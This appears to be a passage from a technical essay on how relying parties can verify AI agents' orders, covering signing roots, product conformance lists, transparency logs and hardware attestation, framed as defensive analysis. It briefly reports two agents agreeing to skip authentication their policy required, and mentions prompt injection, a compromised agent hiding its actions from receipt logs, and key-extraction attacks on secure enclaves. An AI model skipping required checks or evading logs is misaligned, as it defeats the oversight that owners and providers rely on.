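Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper*, describes a system in which one service, called the Root, signs a record for every agent it accepts. Two other kinds of organisation work beneath it. Registrars admit agents, and Discovery nodes let other agents search for them. If the customer and the cloud provider both used OpenAgenet, the renewal would go roughly like this:

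1. The customer writes an identity document for its purchasing agent, with the agent's public key and the subject areas it may work in.
2. A Registrar sends a random challenge, and the agent signs it to prove that it holds the private key. The Registrar then issues a credential and submits the document to the Root.
3. The Root checks the Registrar's authority, the credential and the document, then signs the accepted version.
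4. The agent sends its order in a signed envelope. The provider checks the agent's key against the Root's record and confirms that the message is recent and is not a copy of an earlier one.

The Root does not choose the Registrars and Discovery nodes alone. A committee, or a similar group that acts by threshold vote, decides which of them may operate and publishes the decisions on a blockchain. Xu expresses the rule as

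$$\text{InfraAuth}(s) = \text{Active}(G_\gamma(s)) \wedge \text{Valid}(VC_\rho(s))$$

Here $s$ is a Registrar or Discovery node, $G_\gamma(s)$ is its latest status under the committee's decisions, and $VC_\rho(s)$ is its credential from the Root. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". If the committee suspends a Registrar, its existing credential is no longer enough for it to operate. A Registrar the committee has approved still cannot operate until the Root issues it a credential.

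This is a sensible defence against a bad Registrar, but no equivalent rule constrains the Root. Xu concedes that the blockchain does not make a stolen Root key or a captured committee "cryptographically distinguishable from legitimate trust-domain action". A thief with the key could sign a new version of the purchasing agent's record that contains the thief's public key, and the provider's checks would all pass. The customer might notice a version that it never submitted, but only from evidence outside the chain of signatures.

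The committee's blockchain process also does not cover replacing the Root's key. The design allows for several trust domains, each with its own Root, but leaves the rules for connecting them to future work. Until those rules exist, a provider that loses confidence in one Root has no standard way to verify the same agents through another.

OpenAgenet also guarantees less about agents than its detailed admission process might suggest. Its basic registration credential doesn't tie an agent to a verified company unless the Registrar has a specific policy requiring it. OpenAgenet doesn't cover models, prompts or tool use. Like a dedicated list, it has a single authority, but it doesn't examine the product, which is C2PA's main advantage.

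### From cameras to agents

C2PA's approach works best for a product that behaves the same way every time. A camera maker can show how light reaches the sensor, how the processor creates the file and where the signing key is. Even then, approval does not guarantee that a device is sound. Nikon revoked certificates in 2025 after a flaw let one of its camera models sign an image it had not taken.

An agent has more parts that can change, and different companies control them. The model's developer may release a new version, the customer may rewrite the standing instructions, and an employee may connect another tool. If a purchasing agent supports three model versions and ten optional tools, it has $3 \times 2^{10} = 3{,}072$ possible configurations, even if the instructions stay the same. An approval process based on documents and staff review could not examine them all, and each new model version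 would add 1,024 more.

C2PA already approves software and cloud services, which also change, so the contrast is less sharp than it seems. Its reviewers look mostly at how a product protects its keys and creates its records, and those parts may stay the same through many updates. The definition of an assurance level is harder to apply to agents because it refers to a product's intended behaviour. Perry and Scouten's list of threats for media products includes misuse of the software that creates the claims. With an agent, prompt injection can cause such misuse even when the signing software works as intended.

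A dedicated body could avoid this by approving the component that writes the record and leaving the agent itself alone. C2PA draws a similar line. It takes responsibility for statements about what happened inside a product and leaves statements from people and organisations to other groups. For the renewal, the approved component could be a small recorder that sits between the agent and the internet. The rules could require it to:

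- copy the full order, including the length of the contract
- record the model version, a fingerprint of the prompt and the list of connected tools
- keep its signing key in hardware from which the customer cannot extract it.

The recorder would change rarely, so testing it would be practical. The provider could use the recorder's signature to confirm that the record matches what passed through the recorder. This assurance is limited, but it is more than a domain certificate offers, and it would directly fix the problem of missing fields. The customer could still send some orders by another route, and the provider would still have to rely on the operator's claim about the model version unless the recorder could check it.

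Parts of this already exist in the media standard. C2PA (2026) extended Content Credentials to plain text in version 2.3, so an agent's written report can carry one. The standard can also record a prompt as an input to a piece of content. A companion standard from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) adds a second signature for whoever helped make the content, and Perry and Scouten note that this actor can be "non-human". But a Content Credential describes a file, while a renewal is an action that affects someone else's system. Someone would have to write the rules for describing authority, price limits and contract terms.

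The second signature also needs its own trust list. C2PA's main standard does not identify people or organisations, partly to protect privacy. In November 2025 CAWG was preparing an interim arrangement based largely on email certificates. The IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, keeps a separate list of publishers whose identities it has verified. An agent scheme following this model would need one list for recorders and at least one more for the companies that use them. Existing CAs or the EU's qualified providers could supply the second list.

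### Cost, exclusion and control

Joining a dedicated list takes work even when the certificate is cheap. C2PA charges no licence fee for its standard, and a company can apply without becoming a member. The CAs set their own prices, and SSL.com offers a free tier with one Level 1 certificate for a year and 10,000 time stamps. The larger burden is preparing the security documents, negotiating the legal agreement and, for Level 2, using suitable hardware. SSL.com sells help with the application to customers on its premium tier. The IPTC reported that when it got its own signing tool through the process in 2026, its managing director, Brendan Quinn, offered to share the organisation's "hard-won knowledge" with members.

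Independent testing would make the list more reliable but also raise these costs. A body could limit the increase by requiring outside tests only at higher levels and letting relying parties decide which level they need. For example, a provider might accept a Level 1 record for a $200 renewal but require Level 2 for a $2 million one.

The list is partly meant to exclude issuers, because a relying party learns nothing from a list that admits everyone. C2PA says any organisation running a CA can join if it meets the certificate policy, but the timing of the launch favoured large companies. Google, which runs its own CA, reached the highest assurance level with its Pixel 10 phone in 2025. In *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (February 18, 2026), SSL.com describes itself as the first publicly trusted CA to offer production certificates under the new program. C2PA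 had frozen the interim list seven weeks earlier. If SSL.com is right, a small toolmaker not already on the interim list had no publicly trusted CA to buy from in those weeks.

Being left out could also hurt more with agents than with media. The World Privacy Forum, a research group critical of C2PA, warns that the absence of C2PA data can count against a piece of content. It did not review the conformance program, but the point applies to any widely used list. People can still judge a photo without a credential for themselves, but a gateway that accepts only listed agents would refuse orders from any others. A small developer could lose customers even though no one had found a fault in its software.

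The question of control is harder to answer. C2PA's *Membership* lists 11 steering members, 37 general members and about 450 contributors. C2PA has claimed "more than 6,000 members and affiliates" with live applications, which must include many organisations that are not formal members. The steering members are Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. TikTok joined them in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). Several steering members make products that need the program's approval.

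The steering committee governs the program, and its members join by invitation (C2PA, 2025). An early version of the charter, published by the Joint Development Foundation, the project's legal home, set annual fees of $27,000 for steering members, $5,000 for general members and nothing for contributors. Under that version, the committee seeks consensus and, failing that, decides by a three-quarters vote. With 11 members present and eligible, a decision would need nine votes, so any three companies could block it. Appeals go to the chairperson and the same committee.

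A task force runs the program day to day, and one of its three co-chairs works for Google, whose phone was the first device to reach the highest level. Nothing suggests that Google received favourable treatment, but a rival that failed to qualify would have reason to want someone else to make the decision.

C2PA's defenders can point to its public lists and rules, its legal agreements that include mediation, and its charter, which bars a member from voting on its own removal. Large companies also have the engineers to write a workable standard and the customers to get it widely used, and a list that Google and Adobe ignored would have protected few people. These are good reasons to let large companies help write the rules, but weaker reasons to let them judge applicants. An agent scheme could copy the EU by giving assessments to accredited auditors and appeals to an outside panel.

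A good specification would matter as much as a fair process. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that C2PA's specifications themselves fall short. If a specification has a security flaw, a product that conforms to it can have the same flaw, and every certificate on the list will still verify.

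## The case for public logs and independent witnesses

Every authority described so far can fail without anyone noticing at first. The September hijackers obtained genuine certificates, and a thief with OpenAgenet's Root key could replace an agent's record and every signature would still verify. Supporters of public logs expect such failures to continue, so they would make each authority publish everything it signs in a record that nobody can secretly edit.

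This approach relies on the people best placed to spot a false signature. An auditor who visits a CA once a year cannot know which agents a customer has authorised, but the customer knows and can check the public log. A false certificate also remains in the log as evidence against whoever signed it. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues write in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* that "Transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." An ordinary database on a website would not be enough, because its owner could change an entry and deny having done so.

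### How a log proves what it contains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. The usual function, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

A transparency log arranges hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. Suppose a log contains eight evidence records, and number 6 is the record of the three-year cloud renewal. The log's software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one value is left. With $H$ for the hash function, the levels are:

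| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Records | $h_1, h_2, \ldots, h_8$, one for each record |
| Pairs | $h_{12}=H(h_1,h_2)$, $h_{34}=H(h_3,h_4)$, $h_{56}=H(h_5,h_6)$, $h_{78}=H(h_7,h_8)$ |
| Fours | $h_{1234}=H(h_{12},h_{34})$, $h_{5678}=H(h_{56},h_{78})$ |
| Tree head | $T_8=H(h_{1234},h_{5678})$ |

The log operator signs the tree head, which depends on every record beneath it. To confirm that the renewal record is in the log, the provider needs the record, the signed tree head and three hashes from the operator: $h_5$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$. These three hashes are the inclusion proof. The provider's software then does four calculations:

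1. It hashes record 6 to get $h_6$.
2. It combines $h_5$ and $h_6$ to get $h_{56}$.
3. It combines $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$ to get $h_{5678}$.
4. It combines $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$, and compares the result with the signed $T_8$.

If someone had changed "three years" to "one year", the first calculation would give a different $h_6$, and every later result would differ too.

Doubling the size of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of $n$ records therefore needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes, which is 3 for eight records and 30 for a billion. Thirty hashes take up 960 bytes, so the provider can check one record among a billion without downloading the rest.

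A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the provider saved the tree head when the log had six records, $T_6=H(h_{1234},h_{56})$. When the operator publishes $T_8$, it also supplies $h_{1234}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. The provider combines the first two hashes and checks the result against its saved $T_6$. It then checks that

$$T_8=H(h_{1234},H(h_{56},h_{78}))$$

If both checks pass, the first six records are unchanged and in the same order.

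The proof is useful only to someone who kept the earlier tree head. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, without old tree heads an operator could change a record and recalculate the whole tree without detection. This limits designs such as Jing Zhang's *Right to History* (2026), which keeps a Merkle log of an agent's actions on the owner's computer. The log would help an owner who distrusts the agent, but a provider who distrusts the owner would need tree heads copied from that computer before the dispute.

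### How witnesses prevent two histories

Even saved tree heads don't stop an operator from keeping two trees. Suppose a thief has tricked a CA into certifying a false key for the customer's purchasing agent, and the log operator is helping the thief. The operator shows the provider a tree that includes the false certificate, but shows the customer, who would recognise the certificate as false, a tree without it. Both companies receive valid proofs, and both trees can grow consistently for years.

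The two companies could discover this "split view" by comparing tree heads, since two different signed heads for the same log size prove that the operator cheated. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agent runs, the creators of the web's certificate logs recognised the danger and wanted clients to exchange tree heads, but left the method to later work. In 2016, Ewa Syta and colleagues supplied a method in which independent witnesses countersign each tree head before anyone accepts it.

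A witness stores the last tree head that it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness signs it only if the operator also provides a valid consistency proof. The witness doesn't have to read the records, so checking takes little computation even for a large log. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these countersignatures, gives the example of a log with 20,852,163 entries.

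One countersignature means only that this witness has seen no contradiction, because the operator could take a different tree to each witness. The provider should therefore require several. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses, everyone requires signatures from $k$ of them, and $d$ are dishonest. A split view needs $2k$ signatures in total. Honest witnesses sign only one of the trees and dishonest ones sign both, so the operator can collect at most $n+d$. It can succeed only if

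$$d \ge 2k-n$$

If a log has seven witnesses and requires five signatures, the operator would have to corrupt three witnesses to get two conflicting trees signed. The log could also keep running with two witnesses offline. If it required only three signatures, the operator would not need to corrupt anyone, because it could take one tree to three witnesses and the other tree to the remaining four.

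This calculation assumes that the provider and the customer rely on the same seven witnesses. If their sets had no witnesses in common, the operator could show each set a different tree. Someone must still choose the witnesses, and companies that deal with each other must agree on enough of them. Choosing witnesses is less risky than choosing a CA, because a bad witness can help hide a false certificate but cannot issue one.

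### Certificate Transparency

The largest system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which covers website certificates. According to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*, the browser has required it for every publicly trusted website certificate issued after April 30, 2018. A CA usually complies as follows:

1. It sends the details of the certificate it is about to issue to several public logs.
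2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the certificate and issues it.
4. The visitor's browser checks the timestamps and rejects the certificate if it has too few.

Google Chrome requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. At least two operators must run those logs. An attacker who fools a certificate authority must therefore either let the public see the certificate or corrupt at least two log operators.

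A timestamp is weaker than an inclusion proof because a log could issue a timestamp and never add the certificate. Auditors check that logs add the certificates they have timestamped, while monitors download new entries and search them for suspicious certificates. In the early years, Chrome required one timestamp from a log run by Google. *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) attributes this rule to the small number of log operators at the time. Chrome began auditing timestamps in March 2021. It dropped the rule for certificates issued from April 15, 2022, as announced in *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022). One proposal for a new kind of website certificate would replace the timestamp with an inclusion proof and countersignatures from outside parties.

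Google still decides which logs count in Chrome, so a system meant to reduce reliance on CAs has its own trust list. But this list is easier to keep honestly, because outsiders can check more of what it depends on. Chrome's policy includes tests that each log is append-only and consistent "from every point of view", and outsiders can repeat much of this by calculation, whereas they cannot check whether a CA stores its root key securely.

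### Sigstore for agent descriptions

Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software, logs signatures as well as certificates. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) applies it to Agent Cards, the files in which agents describe themselves to each other. An attacker who breaks into a company's card storage could add malicious tools to a card or redirect the agent's traffic. The usual identity check would still pass because the program presenting the card is genuine.

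Red Hat's design signs the card when the company builds the agent:

1. The company's automated build process on GitHub, a site for hosting code, obtains a token that identifies it.
2. Fulcio, Sigstore's CA, checks the token and issues a certificate that is valid for minutes.
3. The build process signs the card, along with a note of the source code and build steps that produced it.
4. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature and certificate.
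5. The build process deletes the private key.

Before using the card, the receiving system checks the signature and the log entry, and confirms that the expected build process made the card. The signing key no longer exists, so no one can steal it. The log entry is essential because the certificate expires almost at once, and a later verifier needs evidence that the card was signed while the certificate was valid.

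The design still relies on Fulcio's root key and on GitHub to identify the build process. Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, analyse a similar system for packaged software. If an attacker takes over an authorised identity, every check passes, and the remaining defence is that someone notices the log entry. If the owner's monitor runs at intervals of $T_{\text{mon}}$, the delay before detection, $D$, satisfies

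$$0 \le D \le T_{\text{mon}}$$

provided the monitor recognises the entry as false. Fotiou and colleagues suggest that the receiving system could also wait until an entry has been in the log for a set time. In the cloud renewal, if the customer's monitor ran every 15 minutes and the provider waited an hour, the customer would have at least 45 minutes to object. A renewal can easily wait an hour, but an agent bidding in an auction cannot. Their entries also took about 12 minutes to appear in Rekor, so an agent that needs an immediate answer couldn't wait even for the inclusion proof.

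Even with enforcement switched on, Red Hat's software accepts cards that have no Sigstore signature, so that teams can migrate gradually. An attacker who could replace a signed card could therefore substitute an unsigned one. Red Hat acknowledges that its checks do not prove that an agent has the skills its card lists.

### SCITT, a general standard for signed statements

The IETF has extended the idea to signed statements of any kind through a working group called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). The architecture by Birkholz and colleagues became a proposed standard in June 2026. It was written for software supply chains, but the same steps would work for the renewal:

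1. The customer's agent signs the evidence record and sends it to a transparency service, the organisation that runs the log.
2. The service checks the signature against its list of trust roots and applies its own admission rules.
3. The service adds the record to its log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. (Here "receipt" means the log's proof, whereas some agent projects use the word for the evidence record itself.)
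4. The agent sends the record and the receipt to the provider, who can check both without contacting the service.

The customer could no longer replace the record after a dispute began. If the record were too sensitive to share with the service, the customer could register only its hash. But registration doesn't make a record true, and a customer could withhold some records. Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties to refuse any statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust. A provider can follow this advice for orders, because the customer wants them accepted, but not for an embarrassing record that the customer never shows anyone.

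SCITT also needs trust lists at two points, because the provider must decide which transparency services to trust and each service must decide whose signatures to admit. A service's operator can change its list at any time but must publish the list and the admission rules in the service's own log. An auditor could then find out which roots the service accepted on the day of the order and repeat its checks. Keepers of other trust lists could usefully publish theirs in the same way. The architecture also allows several services to register the same record, so the customer and the provider don't have to agree on a single service.

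The standard is new, and its use for agents is less settled than one might infer from the number of proposals. Slides from the IETF (2026), dated July 15, call for corrections to five figures in the published standard. Minutes from the IETF (2025) list two deployed implementations of the receipts the standard relies on, from DataTrails and Microsoft, but no known implementations of the version based on Certificate Transparency's tree. According to the document list on the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, the standard interface for these services was in final editing in late November 2026. The page also lists 39 related drafts, more than a dozen of which concern AI agents. The working group had adopted none of the drafts about agents.

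Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes that the agent's operator sign each record while an independent custodian runs the log. This division suits the renewal because the customer can't edit the log and the custodian can't forge the customer's signature. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, warns that a provider who checks a receipt offline has no protection against a split view unless someone also monitors the log and checks its consistency. The draft doesn't specify how to do this. Toraman's format uses a hash chain, which exposes a deletion from the middle but not from the end. If the disputed renewal were the agent's latest action, the customer could drop that record and present a chain that looked complete.

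### How Sello uses a public log

In Sello, the protocol in which the service that an agent calls signs the receipt, a public log prevents that service from quietly changing its account later. For the renewal, Figuera's design would work like this:

1. The customer gives its agent an access token that contains the customer's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs it, so nobody can substitute a different key.
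2. The agent sends the order and the token to the provider, which checks the token and processes the order.
3. The provider creates a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the order and the response.
4. The provider encrypts the receipt so that only the customer can read it, signs it and submits it to a log with independent witnesses.
5. The customer searches the log for a hash of its token. It checks the proof and the provider's signature, then decrypts the receipt.

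Encryption makes a public log acceptable to companies that don't want competitors to read about their purchases. Outsiders can still see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token, so they could count how often one agent uses a particular provider.

The receipt contains the order's hash, not its text. Unless the provider includes the length of the contract in an optional field, the customer needs an exact copy of the order to tell whether it was for one year or three. The log also gives the provider some protection, because it would show that the provider fixed its version of the order before the dispute began.

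Creating and checking receipts takes little computing time. On an Apple M2 laptop, Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each signed receipt takes 467 bytes, however long the order is. A provider handling 1,000 calls a second would use a little under half of one processor core, and a customer could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so they leave out network delays and the time a real log needs to add an entry. Figuera suggests that providers answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. For a short period, the order would then have gone through but no log would contain the receipt.

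Figuera also compares Sello with seven other receipt schemes, most of which appeared earlier in the discussion of who signs. The two not yet discussed are Tom Farley's draft for signed access decisions and a product from Attested Intelligence, which signs a receipt for each tool call at a checkpoint the operator controls.

| Scheme | Called service signs | Encrypted to the agent's owner | Public log with witnesses | Owner can find receipts in the log |
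|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | No | No | No | No |
| Signet | No | Partly | No | No |
| Pipelock | No | No | No | No |
| Agent Passport System | No | No | No | No |
| Farley's draft | No | No | No | No |
| AgentROA | No | No | Yes | No |
| Attested Intelligence | No | No | Partly | No |
| Sello | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The comparison favours Sello because its columns are Sello's own design goals. The first "no" for Signet is also hard to reconcile with Figuera's description of Signet, in which the server signs response receipts with its own key. A comparison based on the provider's needs would look different, because the provider in the renewal most needs to establish the agent's authority. The Agent Passport System, which scores nothing here, has a separate type of receipt for the limits of that authority.

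### What the log cannot supply

Sello still depends on the registry file of service keys that its root operator signs. A dishonest or hacked root operator could list an impostor's key under the provider's name, and the impostor's receipts would then verify. Customers' software may keep a copy of the file for 24 hours, so a correction could take a day to reach everyone. Figuera names three possible replacements for the file. Sigstore-style identities would shift the customer's trust to a login provider, keys published in DNS to a domain registry, and a certificate system like the web's to a certificate authority.

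A verifiable map, a technique that transparency.dev describes, could make such a registry easier to check. It is a Merkle tree in which each name has one fixed position. The provider could look up its own name to see which key the registry gives to customers, and it could detect a false key if witnesses ruled out split views. Somebody would still have to decide who was entitled to each name.

Zhao's point about missing entries applies to public logs too. If a compromised agent avoids every service that issues Sello receipts, its owner finds an empty log and can't tell whether the agent was idle. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and suggests that chosen services issue receipts at regular intervals, so that a gap would be suspicious. The proposal remains a sketch, partly because a dishonest operator could block the regular receipts too.

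Even when the receipts exist, the customer may not receive all of them. Suppose the purchasing agent placed 20 orders and a search returns ten receipts. All ten can have perfect inclusion proofs, and nothing in them points to the other ten. The cause may be innocent. Rekor, which Sello uses as its first log, doesn't index arbitrary fields, so searching by token may require an extra index that is incomplete. Figuera offers three remedies:

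- The log operator could sign a statement that the results are complete up to a given log size.
- The customer could download the entire log and search it. At 467 bytes each, a billion receipts would take up 467 gigabytes, which is manageable for a monitoring company but excessive for a small customer.
- The provider could send each receipt to several logs, and the customer could search them all.

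Sello's first version includes none of these.

The most immediate problem is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Regulation might give them one, since the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, though it doesn't prescribe Sello's format. Payment systems could refuse to settle transactions without receipts, or customers could pay more to services that issue them. Certificate Transparency overcame the same problem because Chrome could reject certificates that lacked timestamps and websites needed Chrome's users, but nobody has comparable control over the services that agents call.

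### Replacing the certifier with a calculation

All these designs leave a person or organisation in charge of a list. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, argues that no single certifier can do this job over many years. A named person may leave, lose a key or come under legal pressure. A blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, can halt, censor entries or split into rival versions. A single service can fail, and a government or an attacker can seize it.

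Kroehl works for MolTrust, a Zurich company that runs an identity registry for agents, and proposes replacing the certifier's judgement with a calculation. MolTrust would publish data about the relying parties that have joined a scheme, and anyone could run the same formula on it. The scheme would carry weight only if all five of these conditions held:

- Thirty-one days have passed since MolTrust fixed the thresholds, without a valid objection.
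- At least 101 relying parties have passed a filter against fake identities.
- They form at least four independent clusters.
- No party has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No cluster has more than 33%.

This would prevent some abuses. If MolTrust announced that the scheme had 101 members when its data showed 90, any outsider could prove the announcement false. A test that requires all five conditions is also harder to cheat than a simple headcount.

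But MolTrust's registry supplies important inputs. A relying party counts only if it passes the registry's filter and has a high enough trust score, which the registry also computes. Kroehl acknowledges that one organisation runs the registry. Outsiders can catch an error in the calculation, but they couldn't tell from the published data if the registry had left out 20 applicants. The test for independence puts two parties in the same cluster when the sets of parties that endorse them overlap by 80% or more. Someone creating fake parties could avoid this by giving them different endorsers, although MolTrust's other checks would make that harder.

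The five conditions also don't match the problem Kroehl sets out to solve, which is how outsiders can check that the owner of a closed marketplace followed its own admission rules. They measure how many parties have joined and how influence is spread among them, not whether admission decisions were correct, so a marketplace could meet all five and still have wrongly rejected a developer.

The system is also far from the scale it needs. The registry had only dozens of agents in June 2026, and the demonstration uses lower thresholds of 11 parties and three clusters. MolTrust had not yet built the verified register of relying parties, or the means to publish the data's fingerprint on several blockchains in case one fails. In the first phase, anyone who wants to repeat the calculation must sign a data-processing agreement to see the data. A company that joins years later will need a recent starting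 point from a source it already trusts, and Kroehl leaves open who should supply it.

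## The case for roots held by chip makers

Domain certificates, approved-product lists and public logs mostly help the provider establish who signed the renewal order. They are much less useful for establishing which software produced it, so the provider still has to take the customer's word for that. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) objects that in such self-reports "the witness is also the suspect". Sokolov compares them to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew and wants to add the equivalent of a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

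Many server processors can already sign a report on the software they have loaded, using a key that the operator does not hold and is not supposed to be able to extract. This is the best argument for chip makers as trust roots, because the chip measures the software directly, while a certificate authority knows only what an applicant shows it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the resulting division of roles, in which one company runs the chip, another secures it and a third controls the data.

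### How hardware attestation works

The protected part of a processor is a trusted execution environment (TEE). It encrypts a program's memory to keep out everyone else, including the machine's owner. On servers, it usually protects a whole virtual machine, a rented computer that exists in software. For the renewal, attestation would go roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker gives the chip a unique secret. The chip derives a signing key from it, and the maker issues a certificate for the matching public key.
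2. The customer starts the virtual machine that contains its agent. The chip hashes the software as it loads, and the result is the measurement.
3. Before accepting an order, the provider sends a random number. The agent's software asks the chip for a report that includes a hash of the order and that number.
4. The chip signs the report, which also contains the measurement and the version of the chip's own firmware.
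5. The provider follows the chip's certificate up to the maker's root and checks the signature.
6. The provider compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement that the approved software should produce.

The random number stops the customer from reusing an old report, and the order's hash stops the customer from attaching a genuine report to a different order. An independent service can do the last two steps for the provider.

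Sokolov tested the method on an emulated security chip. The checks accepted a correct report and caught a changed model measurement, an old report replayed against a new random number, and a forged outcome attached to a valid report. The experiment shows that the steps work together, but it used no real chip and a short stand-in value instead of the model file.

### What a report could prove about the renewal

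If the provider has the right reference value, a matching report is good evidence that the customer's machine loaded a particular program. The report covers the model only if the measurement includes the model file, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments include it. Many customers don't have the file because the model runs on its developer's servers and they use it over the internet. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes hardware attestation as mostly unavailable in such cases. The customer's chip could confirm which program sent the question, but the developer would have to attest the machine that answered it.

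The measurement could also cover the agent's standing prompt. (The *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* prototype compares prompt hashes, but it does so in ordinary software on the caller's own host, without a signed hardware report.) The employee's request arrives after the software has loaded, so the agent's software would have to add a hash of the request to the report.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, states, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." A chip also cannot attest what the employee meant. The program that turns a request into an order has the same measurement whether the employee asked for one year or three. A chip cannot verify that the agent's inputs were true either, so an agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page would still produce a valid report.

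This limitation matters more for agents than for ordinary software. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a taxonomy of identity risks and controls for AI systems, that attesting a fixed, predictable program effectively attests its behaviour. An agent decides what to do as it runs, so the same measured software can order one year on Monday and three on Tuesday.

The small recorder suggested earlier may be a better target for attestation, because the provider could learn much more from a measurement of its fixed code. The provider could also refuse any order that arrived without a report from the recorder.

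### Proposals for attesting agents

Kurtz and Krawiecka review several designs that try to connect an agent's identity to the machine it runs on. The most complete is the Trusted Agent Platform, from Bodea and colleagues, which runs several agents inside one protected virtual machine and combines their measurements into a single attested identity. It also protects the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model, checks every tool call against a policy, and records each call in a tamper-evident log. For the renewal, this would connect the order to the software, its inputs and the policy decision that allowed it.

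Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues instead gave agents credentials anchored in a shared ledger so that they could authenticate each other without a common identity provider. In one test run, the two agents agreed to skip authentication in one direction, although their policy required it. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that fixed software outside the language model must enforce such checks. A provider that lets the agent decide whether to verify a customer could easily undo all its other precautions.

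An attested agent can also acquire new tools after the measurement. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the agent's tools at the start of a session and measuring them too, an idea they call speculative. Even then, individually harmless tools could leak data when an agent combines them. A newer design in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) checks an agent's observed actions against limits derived from its authorised job. That check could catch the three-year order only if someone had written the one-year limit into the job.

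The taxonomy puts hardware attestation in the last two of its four implementation phases, after companies have listed their agents, assigned owners and replaced long-lived passwords. This order makes sense, because the provider can't learn whom to hold responsible from a report about an agent that nobody has registered.

### Where the reference values come from

The maker's root settles only whether the report is genuine. Someone must also say which measurements are acceptable, and *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* explains why no public database of them exists for machines that record their start-up in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a common security chip. A TPM combines each new measurement $m$ with the value already in a register, $P$:

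$$P_{\text{new}} = H(P_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins two values. Changing any component, or the order in which components load, changes the result. A company with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three start-up disk images has $3 \times 2 \times 4 \times 3 = 72$ valid combinations for one hardware model, and 360 for five models.

Verifiers usually check the list of events behind the final value. But manufacturers have no obligation to publish the values they expect, and most don't, so companies compile their own from machines they believe to be clean. A provider could do this for its own servers but not for those of thousands of customers. *On Attestation Dilution* (Castes, 2026) proposes counting the hashes in a report that a user cannot verify, many of which belong to closed firmware. By that measure, a report with a valid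 signature can still give the provider very little information.

### Who holds the roots

A provider that accepted hardware reports would depend on some of these companies:

| Root holder | What its keys vouch for |
|---|---|
| Intel | Virtual machines protected by its TDX technology, and smaller protected programs under SGX |
| AMD | Virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP |
| NVIDIA | GPUs that run models in a protected mode |
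| Arm licensees | Chips that other companies build to Arm's confidential computing design |
| Cloud providers | Virtual TPMs, and machines that sign with keys AMD lets cloud companies install |

Chip makers came to vouch for agents without anyone choosing them for that role. Cloud companies bought their processors to run services, and anyone who verifies an attestation report from a chip needs the root held by the chip's maker. Intel, Google and Microsoft also run services that check these reports, so the same company may host a machine and verify it.

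Chip makers get less outside scrutiny than web CAs, which must pass regular audits and put their certificates in public logs. The people who rely on chip makers' reports impose no comparable requirement. AMD has accepted some scrutiny voluntarily. According to Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a review by AMD and Google found several flaws in the firmware of AMD's security processor, and AMD published part of that firmware's source code in 2023. But AMD has published nothing about how its chips protect their root secrets. Certificate Transparency doesn't cover chip certificates, so if a maker certified a key that was never in a chip, outsiders would have no log to find it in.

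A log of reference values would be easier to start. Google already publishes one for the factory software of its Pixel phones, and *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* argues that server manufacturers could do the same.

### Attacks on attestation since 2025

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat attestation. They used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). With such a key, they could sign a report for any software, on any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's check with a report from a different computer, while running the work without protection. On AMD's chips, they extracted secrets from a protected virtual machine but not the attestation key.

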